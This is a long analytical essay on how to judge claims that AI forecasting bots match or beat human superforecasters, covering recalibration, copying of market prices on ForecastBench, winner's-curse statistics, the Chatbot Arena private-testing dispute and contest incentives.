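The result behind one of the best-known claims about AI forecasting depended on recalibration. In September 2024 Long Phan and three colleagues, working with the Center for AI Safety, announced a bot with "superhuman" accuracy. It consisted of GPT-4o, two prompts and a simple news search. They compared its forecasts with those of the Metaculus crowd on 177 questions that had already resolved.

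| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Bot before Platt scaling | 0.0999 |
| Bot after Platt scaling | 0.0934 |
| Crowd, not rescaled | 0.0952 |

Before scaling, the bot scored worse than the crowd. Scaling improved its score by 0.0065 and put it ahead by 0.0018. The crowd would have stayed ahead if scaling had improved its score by even a third as much. Scaling might not have helped the crowd, because it worsens forecasts that are already confident enough. But unless the crowd's forecasts are scaled too, nobody can tell whether the bot forecast better than the crowd or led only because its forecasts alone were corrected. The lead was also tiny for 177 questions. In the example of the 200 ministers, the standard error of such a difference was 0.0038, about twice the bot's lead.

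Critics also had more basic objections. The test was retrospective, so the organisers had to keep the bot from seeing anything published after the date of each forecast. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* argues that later information contaminated the results, and one suspected source was Google's date filter, which sometimes misdates articles. Paleka and colleagues treat this kind of leakage as a general problem with tests on past events. FutureSearch also cites Danny Halawi, who had led a more careful study of AI forecasting earlier that year and found that the bot's results did not hold up on a different set of questions. Halawi reported this informally in a social media thread, and FutureSearch sells AI forecasting, a conflict of interest it disclosed. Even so, the published scores clearly show that the adjustment for the crowd is missing, which is enough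 to leave the claim unproven.

The other claim came from *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024), which compared the median forecast of twelve language models with the median of a crowd drawn from 925 people on 31 questions from a live Metaculus tournament. The models could not have seen the answers, because nobody knew them yet, and both sides' forecasts were aggregated. The study found no statistically significant difference, but with only 31 questions this is weak evidence that the two were equally accurate. A further analysis found them equivalent, but it allowed a gap of up to 0.081 in Brier score. FutureSearch notes that the human crowd scored 0.19, so a forecaster who answered 50% to every question, and scored 0.25, would also have counted as equivalent to the crowd.

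In the second half of the study, Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast and let them revise their own. This improved accuracy by 17% to 28%, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better, so in this case the models' judgement about how to use the human forecast added less than a fixed rule would have.

### What a fair comparison requires

Unequal comparisons can favour either side. When Bastani and colleagues presented results from ForecastBench, a reader objected that they had compared a single model with the median of a group of superforecasters, and suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of superforecasters. Against a group median, a single model has to overcome the benefit of averaging as well as the forecasters' skill. This makes it more impressive if models have now drawn level,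 as the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* suggests.

The reader's rule is a good one and should also cover recalibration. If one side's forecasts go through Platt scaling, the other side's should too, with coefficients chosen on other questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a system that searches the news and combines several runs, comes close to this. It plots the scores of the system and of a superforecaster group over a range of coefficients. With its coefficient fixed at √3, the system beat the superforecasters even when they had their best coefficient, 1.72. Scaling improved the superforecasters' scores, which shows why both sides should get it. Unequal recalibration therefore doesn't explain the system's lead, but leakage might, because the questions had already resolved.

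What counts as one forecaster is less obvious. Even Metaculus's simple bots combine five forecasts per question. Repeated runs of a single model are a bit like one person rethinking a question, so it seems reasonable to count such a bot as an individual. A bot that combines forecasts from several companies' models is closer to a committee, and a single run is a better measure of how good any one of those models is.

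The Metaculus contest is the fairest large comparison so far. Both teams had ten members, were chosen using earlier or separate questions, and had their forecasts combined by the same rule. Conditions still weren't perfectly even, because the Pros had three days per question and could talk to each other, while the bots forecast in the last hour and a half and could use the latest news. The contest supports the claim that a team of good bots now forecasts about as well as a team of Pros, give or take a few points, but it doesn't show that a typical bot is as good as a typical Pro, and the spring rankings are evidence against that.

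A cheap ensemble is a real product for someone who just needs forecasts, even if its accuracy comes partly from averaging. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, the 15 best bots in the fall 2025 tournament cost about $1.40 each per question to run, so ten of them would cost about $14. Nobody can hire ten Pros for three days at that price. But anyone can take a median, and some of the strongest bots are open source, so a company that sells an ensemble should expect that competitors can build something similar. If it sells only one bot, it can't claim the ensemble's accuracy for that bot.

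## Forecasts built on a price the system was shown

Some tests of AI forecasting supply a recent prediction-market price with every question, much as Schoenegger and colleagues gave their models the human crowd's forecast. A system can then score well by repeating the price, even if it could not have forecast the event without it.

A system can forecast well by repeating the price it was shown, because prices are usually good forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the platforms' collective forecasts implied, but the researchers found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

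The copying baseline is the score a forecaster gets by submitting, unchanged, the price it was shown. It is the natural substitute baseline for any test that supplies a price. On 3,175 resolved market questions from ForecastBench, Dominus calculates that the price shown to entrants had a Brier score of 0.0843. A one-line program that submitted this price would therefore have scored 66% lower (better) than one that always answered 50%.

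### The parity dispute

In October 2025, ForecastBench's organisers, Bastani and colleagues, reported that GPT-4.5 ranked first among AI models on market questions, ahead of several newer models, on the leaderboard where models are shown market prices. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. The organisers called this copying a shortcut that revealed little about the model's capabilities.

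Cassi AI, a company that entered the benchmark soon afterwards, used the price more deliberately. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe its system in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The system researched a question, collected forecasts from two models and had another model combine them. On market questions, it then compared the combined forecast with the price. If the two differed a lot, a language model reviewed the forecast and could change it. The version with this step beat the version without it by nearly 0.01 in Brier score. If that figure covers all questions, as the other scores in the post do, the gain on market questions, which make up half the set, was nearly 0.02.

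In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters still led on market questions, scoring 80.3 on the Brier Index against 75.8 for the best AI system. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had likely reached parity with superforecasters. The institute tested the hypothesis that each leading system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, and got one-sided p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system, the highest-ranked AI entry, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These results are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a modest difference in either direction.

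The institute cautioned that the results were more consistent with parity than with AI superiority, and that the rankings could shift as more questions resolved. It had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depended on a statistical extrapolation that was becoming less reliable.

Cassi and one anonymous entry also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The institute considered this significant because market questions often call for judgement about one-off events, while dataset questions favour systems that can look up a lot of data.

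Later that month, Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. The company's usual method relies on teams that discuss a question and keep revising their answers. It also complained that the July announcement did not mention the 0.994 correlation, and that nobody had established whether the top systems were forecasting or just processing market prices. It added that some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, hardly needed judgement about novel events.

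As outside evidence, Good Judgment cited a Financial Times test of an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. By Good Judgment's account, the AI did as well as the market but no better. Before the September 2025 meeting, it cited Polymarket and CME FedWatch, a tool that turns futures prices into probabilities. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it relied heavily on market trackers. So a system that can search the web can find a market price even if the testers don't supply one. The Federal Reserve holds only eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test covers too few decisions to detect a small advantage over the market.

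Good Judgment also pointed out that Metaculus's Pros had beaten the bots "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest. The near-tie that Wilson reported for summer 2026 has since made that argument out of date.

The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results appear to have come out by early December. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), written in late November after conversations with people at the institute, still cited the July announcement as the evidence from ForecastBench.

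### The copying baseline on ForecastBench

The dispute left open what a score of 75 or 76 on market questions says about forecasting ability. Dominus, who writes under a pseudonym, answered this in August 2026 by working through the benchmark's code and data. ForecastBench produces a market score in these steps:

1. Ten days before the deadline, the organisers record each question's market price, which goes into the prompt.
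2. After the question resolves, they take the squared error of the entrant's forecast and subtract the squared error of the market price on the deadline day.
3. They average these differences over the entrant's questions. A negative average means that the entrant beat the deadline price.
4. They add a constant, C, which is the deadline price's average squared error over all market questions. On 11 August 2026 this was 0.0769.
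5. They convert the sum to the Brier Index, (1 − √sum) × 100.

Someone who submitted the deadline price would get zero in step 3 and an index score of (1 − √0.0769) × 100, or about 72.3. The price in the prompt is ten days older, and its Brier score was 0.0076 worse on the 3,175 questions where Dominus could compare the two. Copying the older price therefore gives (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) × 100, or 70.93.

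| Forecaster or rule | Score on market questions (higher is better) | Points above the copying baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi | 76.6 | 5.7 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 4.7 |
| Market price on the deadline day | 72.3 | 1.3 |
| Market price shown in the prompt | 70.9 | 0 |

Readers can check most of this calculation against the institute's publications. Bastani and colleagues confirm that the prices shown are typically ten days old and that the market's Brier score sets each question's difficulty. Kučinskas and colleagues give the formula for the index. The superforecasters beat the deadline price by 0.0173 on average. Adding C to −0.0173 and converting gives 75.6, the score on the leaderboard.

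The most striking figures in the analysis depend more on Dominus's own calculations, and the post links to the code for them. Dominus tested each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none were significantly better.

Dominus describes the 442 as worse than the price they were shown, but the tests compared them with the deadline price, which the entrants were not given. Some of the 442 may have matched or beaten the older price in their prompts. The index scores allow a comparison with that older price, though without a test of significance. On the leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries (75%) scored no higher than the baseline that copied it. When the standard is the deadline price, which is ten days newer, the number rises to 239 (88%).

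The fairer baseline price depends on what an entrant could look up. Dominus thinks a copier could not get the deadline price. But the institute told Dominus that it uses this price because tournament systems have tools, and a system with web access can find a current price when it submits. Cassi's system searches the web, so its lead over a copier with the same access would be about 4.3 points rather than 5.7.

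Only Cassi and the superforecasters came close to convincingly beating the deadline price. Cassi's Brier score was better than the price's by 0.0220 (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403), and the superforecasters' was better by 0.0173 (95% interval 0.0016 to 0.0354). Neither result is statistically significant after correcting for 527 tests. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the price, and even if none of them had a real advantage, about two would look clearly better by chance.

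Dominus argues that these two results should be read without the correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human comparison group from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out for its high rank on the same benchmark, probably based on some of the same questions.

#### Comparing 2024 with 2026

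The calculation also clarifies the complaint about old human forecasts. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered the questions once, on 21 July 2024, and 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. The AI systems now on the leaderboard answered other questions, so the two groups are compared through the market price. Cassi's higher rank means it beat the prices of 2026 by slightly more than the superforecasters beat the prices of July 2024. The difference between the two leads is 0.005, much less than the uncertainty in either.

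ForecastBench compares the forecasts with prices from the same month, so their age alone does not make the comparison unfair. But only a new round can show whether markets have become harder or easier to beat since 2024, or whether superforecasters working in teams with today's AI tools would do better than they did then.

The published index makes comparisons over time even harder. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and their lead over the market had not changed. The score fell because the constant C rose by 37% after the market did worse on newly resolved questions. The rise in C also affects Good Judgment's April claim that the best AI's error was about 50% larger than the superforecasters', at 0.059 against 0.039. With the August value of C, the same gap of 0.020 would make the AI's error only about a third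 larger.

An uneven mix of questions could also distort the comparison. Half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which leaves little room to improve on them. Dominus found that the average entrant did best against the market where the price was closest to 50%, so a forecaster who got more of those questions would have an advantage. But adjusting for the superforecasters' mix increased their lead by only 0.0006.

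### Scores with and without the price

ForecastBench runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. These models have no search tools. Dominus compared 30 such pairs of runs, covering 2,916 pairs of forecasts, and found that including the price raised the score in 29 of the 30 pairs of runs. The median improvement was about 16 index points.

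Without the price, the models' median score was 51.5, barely above the 50 they would have scored by always answering 50%. With the price, their median was 68.1, so nearly all of their apparent skill came from it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, which means the models' changes to it made their forecasts worse on average.

These results can't be extended to Cassi or the other outside entries, which have search tools and no paired runs. Dominus could only measure how closely their forecasts resembled the market. Of 531 forecast sets, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the deadline price, including nine above 0.99. One anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard came within half a percentage point of a market price on 67% of questions.

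Dominus warns that resemblance does not prove copying. If an event's market price is 1%, a well-informed forecaster who has never seen the price may well say 1% too, and half of the questions had prices near one end of the scale. A low correlation does not prove independence either. If a system started from the price and added random changes, its forecasts would correlate less with the price, but all of their accuracy would still come from the market.

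Hiding the price is a more direct test. *AIA Forecaster*, a paper by developers at the investment firm Bridgewater, compares runs with and without the market price on ForecastBench market questions, both for their own system and for a language model without search. When the price was withheld, the websites of the largest prediction markets were also blocked.

| Forecaster | Brier score without the price | Brier score with the price |
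|---|---|---|
| Language model without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| AIA Forecaster, with search | 0.085 | 0.075 |
| Price copied unchanged | – | 0.096 |

The model without search again did worse than the price it was shown. The AIA Forecaster beat the price without seeing it, and improved further when shown it. Results on the same questions also independently support Dominus's argument, because the best overall AI forecaster in the original ForecastBench study had scored 0.109 on them and so would also have done better by copying the price.

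However, there were only 76 of these questions, and some had probably not yet resolved. Only 57 market questions from the superforecasters' round had resolved by August 2026, more than a year after the system's tests. According to the conference presentation of ForecastBench (2025), the benchmark initially scored unresolved market questions against the crowd's latest forecast. Under that rule, a forecaster who correctly spotted a mistake in the market could lose points for it until the question resolved.

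The two columns of the table are useful to different people. A trader can look up the price, so the relevant figure is how much a system improves on it. A shipping company that wants forecasts of delays in its own building projects has no market price to look up, so it should use the scores without the price.

### Whether a forecast adds anything to the price

A system's forecasts can score worse than the market's overall and still contain information that the price lacks. In an invented example, a market gives each of ten company mergers a 60% chance of going through. A system gives five of them 100% and the other five 10%. Four of the first five go through, and two of the second five. The market's Brier score is 0.24 and the system's is 0.265, which is worse. The system correctly rated the first five as more likely to go through, but it was overconfident about the difference. Averaging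 its forecasts with the market's gives 80% for the first five and 35% for the others, which scores 0.201, better than either alone.

This suggests a better test than a straight contest with the price. Let m be the market price, s the system's forecast and y the outcome, and combine the forecasts as

m + w(s − m)

The weight w says how far to move from the price towards the system's forecast. At w = 0 the result is the price, and at w = 1 it is the system's forecast. The weight that gives the lowest squared error is

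w = average of (y − m)(s − m) ÷ average of (s − m)²

The numerator is positive when the system tends to differ from the price in the direction of the outcome. A system that disagrees at random gets a weight near zero. If a system copies the price exactly, s − m is always zero, so the weight is undefined and the combination always equals the price. Testers should choose the weight on one set of questions and measure the benefit on others, because a weight fitted to the test questions can't make the combination score worse on them than the price.

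Subtracting the market's score from every forecaster's score does not achieve the same thing. *Beyond Brier*, a preprint from a forecasting vendor, points out that this leaves the ranking unchanged when all forecasters answer the same questions.

The developers of the AIA Forecaster ran the combination test on 322 markets about politics, economics and technology. They left out markets with fewer than 5,000 contracts traded, because a price based on little trading is easier to beat. They asked about each market on five dates, for a total of 1,610 questions.

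| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 model | 0.132 |
| AIA Forecaster | 0.126 |
| Market price | 0.111 |
| Market price and AIA Forecaster combined | 0.106 |

On its own, the system was clearly less accurate than the market. When the two forecasts were combined, the system got a weight of 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.47, and the combination's error was about 0.005 lower than the market's. The developers scored each question with weights fitted to the other questions, so the improvement isn't just the result of fitting the weights to the answers.

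The formula also shows how a weaker forecaster could help. The reported scores and weight imply that the system's forecasts typically differed from the price by about 21 percentage points. Those differences were much too large, so the system was less accurate than the market. But they were in the right direction often enough that moving a third of the way from the price to the system's forecast improved on the price.

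On the older ForecastBench questions, by contrast, the system got a weight of 0.87, and adding the price worsened its score from 0.075 to 0.079. Whether a system adds information therefore depends on the market. Some of the ForecastBench questions came from platforms where people do not trade for real money, and prices there may have been easier to improve on.

#### Reasons for caution

The improvement of 0.005 is small enough for other explanations to matter. One is leakage, since the questions had already resolved. Leakage is especially harmful in this test because if a system has seen the outcome, its forecasts will differ from the price in the right direction. The developers estimated that 1.65% of search results contained some later information. On ForecastBench, removing every response that their checking program had flagged changed the system's score by only 0.0002, which is reassuring,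 but the program missed some leaks. *AI Forecasting in 2026* considers the report the most careful of the studies claiming parity with superforecasters, but does not regard its tests on past events as conclusive.

Live markets avoid the problem. In August 2025 the developers had the system forecast some, again without showing it any prices. On the 64 that closed by the end of the month, it scored 0.100, better than the market's 0.111. This is encouraging, but with so few markets the difference was not statistically significant. The developers also scored forecasts on 1,750 open markets by how close they came to the market price. That is a sensible check on a system that cannot see prices, but a system that can see them would get a perfect score by copying them.

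The combination might also have helped merely by recalibrating prices that were generally too cautious. Testers can rule this out by first using earlier questions to recalibrate the price, then measuring what the system adds. They should also combine the price with forecasts from a cheap, ordinary model. If o3 improved the price as much as the AIA Forecaster did, the developers' extra work would deserve no credit for the improvement.

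The 1,610 questions provide less evidence than 1,610 independent questions would, because each market supplied five questions with the same outcome. A gain in accuracy also would not necessarily make money, since traders must pay trading costs and find someone willing to trade at the quoted price.

### Knowing when to leave the price alone

The superforecasters in ForecastBench saw the market prices too. Dominus found prices attached to all 90 market questions in the human set, and the forecasters' explanations refer to them. One superforecaster wrote that the current price of 36% was "about right". So it would be unfair to discount Cassi's score for using the price without also discounting the superforecasters' score. Both should get credit for what they added to the price, and by that standard they are close.

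Some other evidence suggests that superforecasters can improve on markets, though most of it reaches the public through Good Judgment. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* quotes a Financial Times analysis in which superforecasters were on average 30% more accurate than futures markets about Federal Reserve decisions in 2024 and 2025. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket on 16 races. Those scores assume that the Democrat won in Alaska, where counting was unfinished.

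The Senate result is weaker than it looks. About four-fifths of the superforecasters' lead over Polymarket comes from Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas, where they were more confident in the Democrat and the Democrat won. A single national swing towards the Democrats could explain all four wins, so the result may reflect one good judgement rather than several.

Leaving a good price alone also takes judgement. Suppose a market gives an interest-rate cut a 92% chance. A forecaster who raises this to 100% improves the Brier score on that question by 0.0064 if the cut happens and worsens it by 0.1536 if it does not. One mistake therefore cancels the gains from 24 successes, and the change improves the expected score only if the true chance is above 96%. Superforecasters took this kind of risk successfully before the September 2025 meeting, when, according to Good Judgment, they stayed at 100% while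 the market was in the low 90s.

ForecastBench's own models evidently lacked this judgement, since their forecasts were less accurate than the prices they were given. A system that matches the copying baseline has avoided that mistake, but its score doesn't show whether it checked every price and found nothing to correct, or never checked. The one-line program that copies the price would score the same, so the result is no reason to credit the system with forecasting.

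An overall average can hide the skill of a system that departs from the market price rarely but well. If it copies the price on 90 questions out of 100 and improves the Brier score by 0.10 on each of the other ten, its average improvement is only 0.01. Testers can also report how often the system departed from the price by more than a few points, and how much its score improved or worsened on those questions. They should set the threshold for a departure in advance and count failures as well as successes. For a system like Cassi's, which makes its own forecast before looking at the market, they can compare the final forecasts with the results of always keeping the original forecast and of always submitting the price. If the final forecasts beat both, and also beat a fixed average of the two, the system has shown that it can identify when the market is likely to be wrong.

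## Picking the best of many results

Dominus ran 527 tests and allowed for that number before concluding that no entry on ForecastBench had clearly beaten the market price. With so many tests, a few entries could have looked better than the price through luck alone. The same caution applies to the winner of a bot tournament, the top model on a leaderboard and the one version of a model a developer chooses to release, because people pay attention to each only after seeing that it did well.

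"Best of N" can mean two things. A developer may run ten versions of a bot through a season of questions and announce the score of whichever did best. This inflates the score because the developer chooses the version after the scoring. Or a system may write ten answers to one question, check them, and submit one that passes, all before scoring. A system that chooses well has a real ability, although part of it lies in the checker.

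### How far the best score overshoots

Suppose ten equally good systems take a test, so their scores differ only by chance. Let Φ(x) be the chance that a single system scores less than x standard errors above its true level, assuming that errors follow a bell curve. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten systems score below that mark is Φ(x)^10. This chance is 50% when Φ(x) is 0.933, which happens at x = 1.50. So half the time, the top score is at least 1.5 standard errors too high. On average, this selection effect makes the top score 1.54 standard errors too high.

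The last column of the table shows the calculation for a 400-question test taken by systems that would all get 70% right in the long run. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/400), or 2.3 percentage points.

| Equally good systems | Expected excess of the top score, in standard errors | Expected top score when every system's true level is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71.3% |
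| 10 | 1.54 | 73.5% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75.7% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 77.4% |

When systems answer the same questions, their errors are correlated, because an easy set of questions raises all their scores. If the correlation is r, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r). At a correlation of 0.5, the top score among ten systems would overshoot by an average of 1.09 standard errors rather than 1.54.

Real systems are rarely all equally good, so the winner is usually better than average as well as luckier. Let s be the standard error of each score and d the standard deviation of the systems' true levels. If both follow bell curves, the expected share of the winner's lead over the average system that comes from luck is

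s² ÷ (s² + d²)

If the systems differ as much as the errors in measuring them do, half of the winner's lead is luck, and if they differ three times as much, only a tenth is. The winner is probably good, but it will probably do less well next time, an effect called the winner's curse.

The substitution test deals with this by giving the substitute the same number of tries, so a developer who reports the best of ten runs should compare it with an ordinary model's best of ten. A cleaner solution is to test the winner again on new questions and report only the new score, since luck on the old questions doesn't affect it. Metaculus did something similar when it chose its team of ten bots using questions that the Pros had not answered.

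### Whether the top model is the best one

*The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) examines how often a leaderboard's top model is truly the best, meaning it would still lead on an unlimited supply of similar questions. The researchers used data calibrated to the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking of language models, and repeatedly redrew the questions. The top model was truly the best between 0% and 58% of the time.

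Printing a 95% confidence interval beside each score does not solve this, because each interval covers one model considered alone. Calling a model the best means comparing it with every rival, and each comparison adds another chance of being misled by luck. Suppose someone makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good models, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 is tested at a 0.25% threshold.

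*The Leaderboard Lottery* recommends naming a set of plausible winners instead of a single one. In outline, the procedure works like this:

1. Draw a new sample of questions at random from the test, allowing repeats.
2. Rescore every model on that same sample, so that the difficulty of the questions affects them all.
3. Repeat this many times to learn how much the gaps between models vary by chance.
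4. Keep every model that luck alone could have put behind the leader.

On the six leaderboard tasks in the study, the resulting sets contained between 8 and 35 models. The method requires only each model's score on each question, which leaderboard operators already have.

A model that ranks first by chance is not necessarily a bad choice. If 20 models are within half a percentage point of each other, the one in first place will seldom be the true best, but someone who picks it loses almost nothing. The error matters mainly when a company advertises first place as proof of superiority, though it also matters to engineers choosing between components. For example, noise could explain the score differences that Metaculus found between its eleven DeepSeek-R1 bots, which used different search arrangements. If all eleven arrangements were equally good, a developer who copied the top one could expect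 its score to be about 1.6 standard errors too high.

### The Chatbot Arena dispute

Developers can also select the best result themselves. In 2025, researchers who audited Chatbot Arena reported that some companies tested several unreleased versions of a model there and published the rating of only one. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks. The researchers found no private variants from academic labs.

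Arena ratings use the same scale as chess ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. With a lead of 11 points, it should win 51.6%.

The researchers simulated how much private testing could raise a rating. They gave a family of variants an average rating of 1,200 and recorded the highest rating as the number of variants grew. Their paper gives two estimates of the gain, about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 points from testing 20. These estimates require very different spreads in the measured ratings, with a standard deviation of about 65 points for the first and about 27 for the second.

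They also tried private testing on the Arena itself, using models from Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the Arena they were identical. The copies received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, received 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

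LMArena, the company that runs the Arena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* (2025). It objected that the size of the simulated gain came from a spread the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. It added that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their ratings did not differ by more than ordinary noise. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity, and that Cohere had tested nine models before release.

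#### Who was right

LMArena was right about how much luck can raise a rating. If a model's contests are all evenly matched and its opponents' ratings are known, the standard error of its rating is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. This is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes and 11 points after 1,000. The best of 27 identical variants should score about two standard errors above its true rating, or 13 points after 3,000 votes and 22 after 1,000. On these numbers, luck alone can't produce a gain of 100 points.

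The two copies were the same model, so their ratings differed only by chance. A developer who publishes the higher rating and drops the lower one gains from that chance, even though the confidence intervals overlap. Four models were rated within the 17 points between the two copies, so a gain of 11 points would move a model up two or three places in that part of the leaderboard.

A lucky lead shrinks more slowly if the Arena keeps the votes from private testing. If a variant has a lucky lead of 11 points from 3,000 votes, its combined rating is still about 5.5 points too high after another 3,000, and it takes 27,000 new votes in total to reduce the excess to about one point. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's rating "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes after release. The label is a useful warning,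 but calculating the public rating from new votes alone would remove this bias, and it would also cover developers who tested ten variants or fewer.

LMArena also argued that any substantial gain has to come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. Private testing does find variants that are really better by the Arena's standard. The 38-point gap between the two versions of Aya-Vision-32B is about twice its standard error, so part of it is probably real. However, the researchers described these as versions of one model, each slightly better on different benchmarks. A developer who tries many such versions can find the one whose style Arena visitors like most, even if it's no better at anything else. New votes will not remove this advantage, because new visitors tend to have similar tastes.

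The researchers identified a real bias but overstated how much of it could be luck. LMArena's estimate of 11 points is plausible for the effect of luck, but it leaves out what developers gain by tailoring a model to the Arena. Whatever the official policy was, Meta had 27 chances to find a version that voters liked, compared with one for a university lab that submitted a single model. Publishing the number of private variants next to each rating would let readers judge this advantage.

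### Why contests reward bold bets

A forecaster who wants to win a contest has a reason to exaggerate, even if the scoring rule rewards honest probabilities on average. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a system in September 2024 predicting political and economic events in 2025, such as whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. An honest system estimates the probability of each event under both election results and averages them. A system that assumes one party will win can do very well on dozens of questions if it guesses right. If it guesses wrong, it will do badly, but in most contests finishing last is no worse than finishing tenth.

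Paleka and colleagues also model this with a toy example. Someone secretly flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, a second coin will come up heads two-thirds of the time, and if it lands tails, one-third of the time. Three forecasters give a probability of heads for every flip of the second coin. One always says 2/3, another 1/3, and the honest one 1/2. The table gives their expected log scores per flip, where closer to zero is better.

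| Forecast | Second coin favours heads | Second coin favours tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| Always 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| Always 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but comes second whichever way the secret coin landed, if the contest is long enough for the expected scores to decide the ranking. In a contest of 50 flips, they finish first only when the number of heads is between 21 and 29, which happens about one time in eight. The two bold forecasters split the other wins equally.

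Maximizing an expected score is different from maximizing the chance of coming first. Human contestants know this, and the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to structuring answers "to maximize my probability of winning". An AI system can win this way without planning to. If a hundred systems have different biases, some will by chance be overconfident in the direction events take, and one of those is likely to finish first.

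It isn't known whether this explains any real bot's victory. Paleka and colleagues point out that language models are often inconsistent, which would make it hard for them to stick to one bet across many questions. They suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, changing both the forecast dates and the dates when the questions resolve. The 2024 election would then affect only one of the tests. They also suggest borrowing from finance, where investors look at how much a fund's returns vary as well as how high they are.

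### Rankings in the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal tournament in which people and bots answer the same fifty or so questions. In spring 2026, two people finished first and second, and a bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports that partway through the summer season, Preseen's bot was in 40th place. At that point, two people and two bots from the spring's top ten were in the top ten again.

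Four names appearing in both top tens suggest some lasting skill, but not much. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that 54 forecasters answered more than three-quarters of the spring questions. If both top tens were random draws from a group of that size, about two names would appear in both on average, and four or more would do so about 7% of the time. The same summary reports that one of Metaculus's in-house bots, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, rose from 37th place in summer 2025 to 23rd in the fall. The bot's underlying model stayed the same, so a newer model can't explain the rise, but a change in the questions or the competition could.

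The summer standings changed again as more questions resolved. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August 2026 a bot called Laertes led with 661 points. The human forecaster Ben Shindel was second with 621, and another bot, manticAI, was fifth with 533. Bots held five of the top ten places, but de Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head competitions.

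Laertes led the fifth-placed bot by 128 points, which is not a large lead for a tournament of this length. In the spring contest between ten Pros and ten bots, the difference between the two teams' scores typically varied by about 18 points from question to question. If the difference between two Cup entrants' scores varies as much, the gap between their totals after fifty questions would have a standard error of about 130 points from luck alone. Individuals' scores probably vary more than teams' scores do. The fall season, which Metaculus (2026) lists as running until 1 January 2027, has no winner yet.

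Alexander cites the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans. The standings fit that view, but first place in one season is weak evidence for it. In the separate summer tournament that Wilson describes, Pros took six of the top ten individual places, down from nine in spring. But there were 274 bots and only ten Pros, so the bots had many more chances of a lucky high score. Combining the same entrants' results over several seasons would be more informative than looking at who won each one.

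Selection is even stronger in stories of bots that made their owners rich on prediction markets, since few people talk about the bots that lost money.

### Choosing an answer before it is scored

Repeated attempts are much more useful when a system can tell which of them succeeded. Suppose a system solves a problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. Its chance of failing every time in k tries is (1 − p)^k, so

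chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance that every try succeeds = p^k

| Chance of success per try | At least one success in 10 tries | All 10 tries succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 90% |

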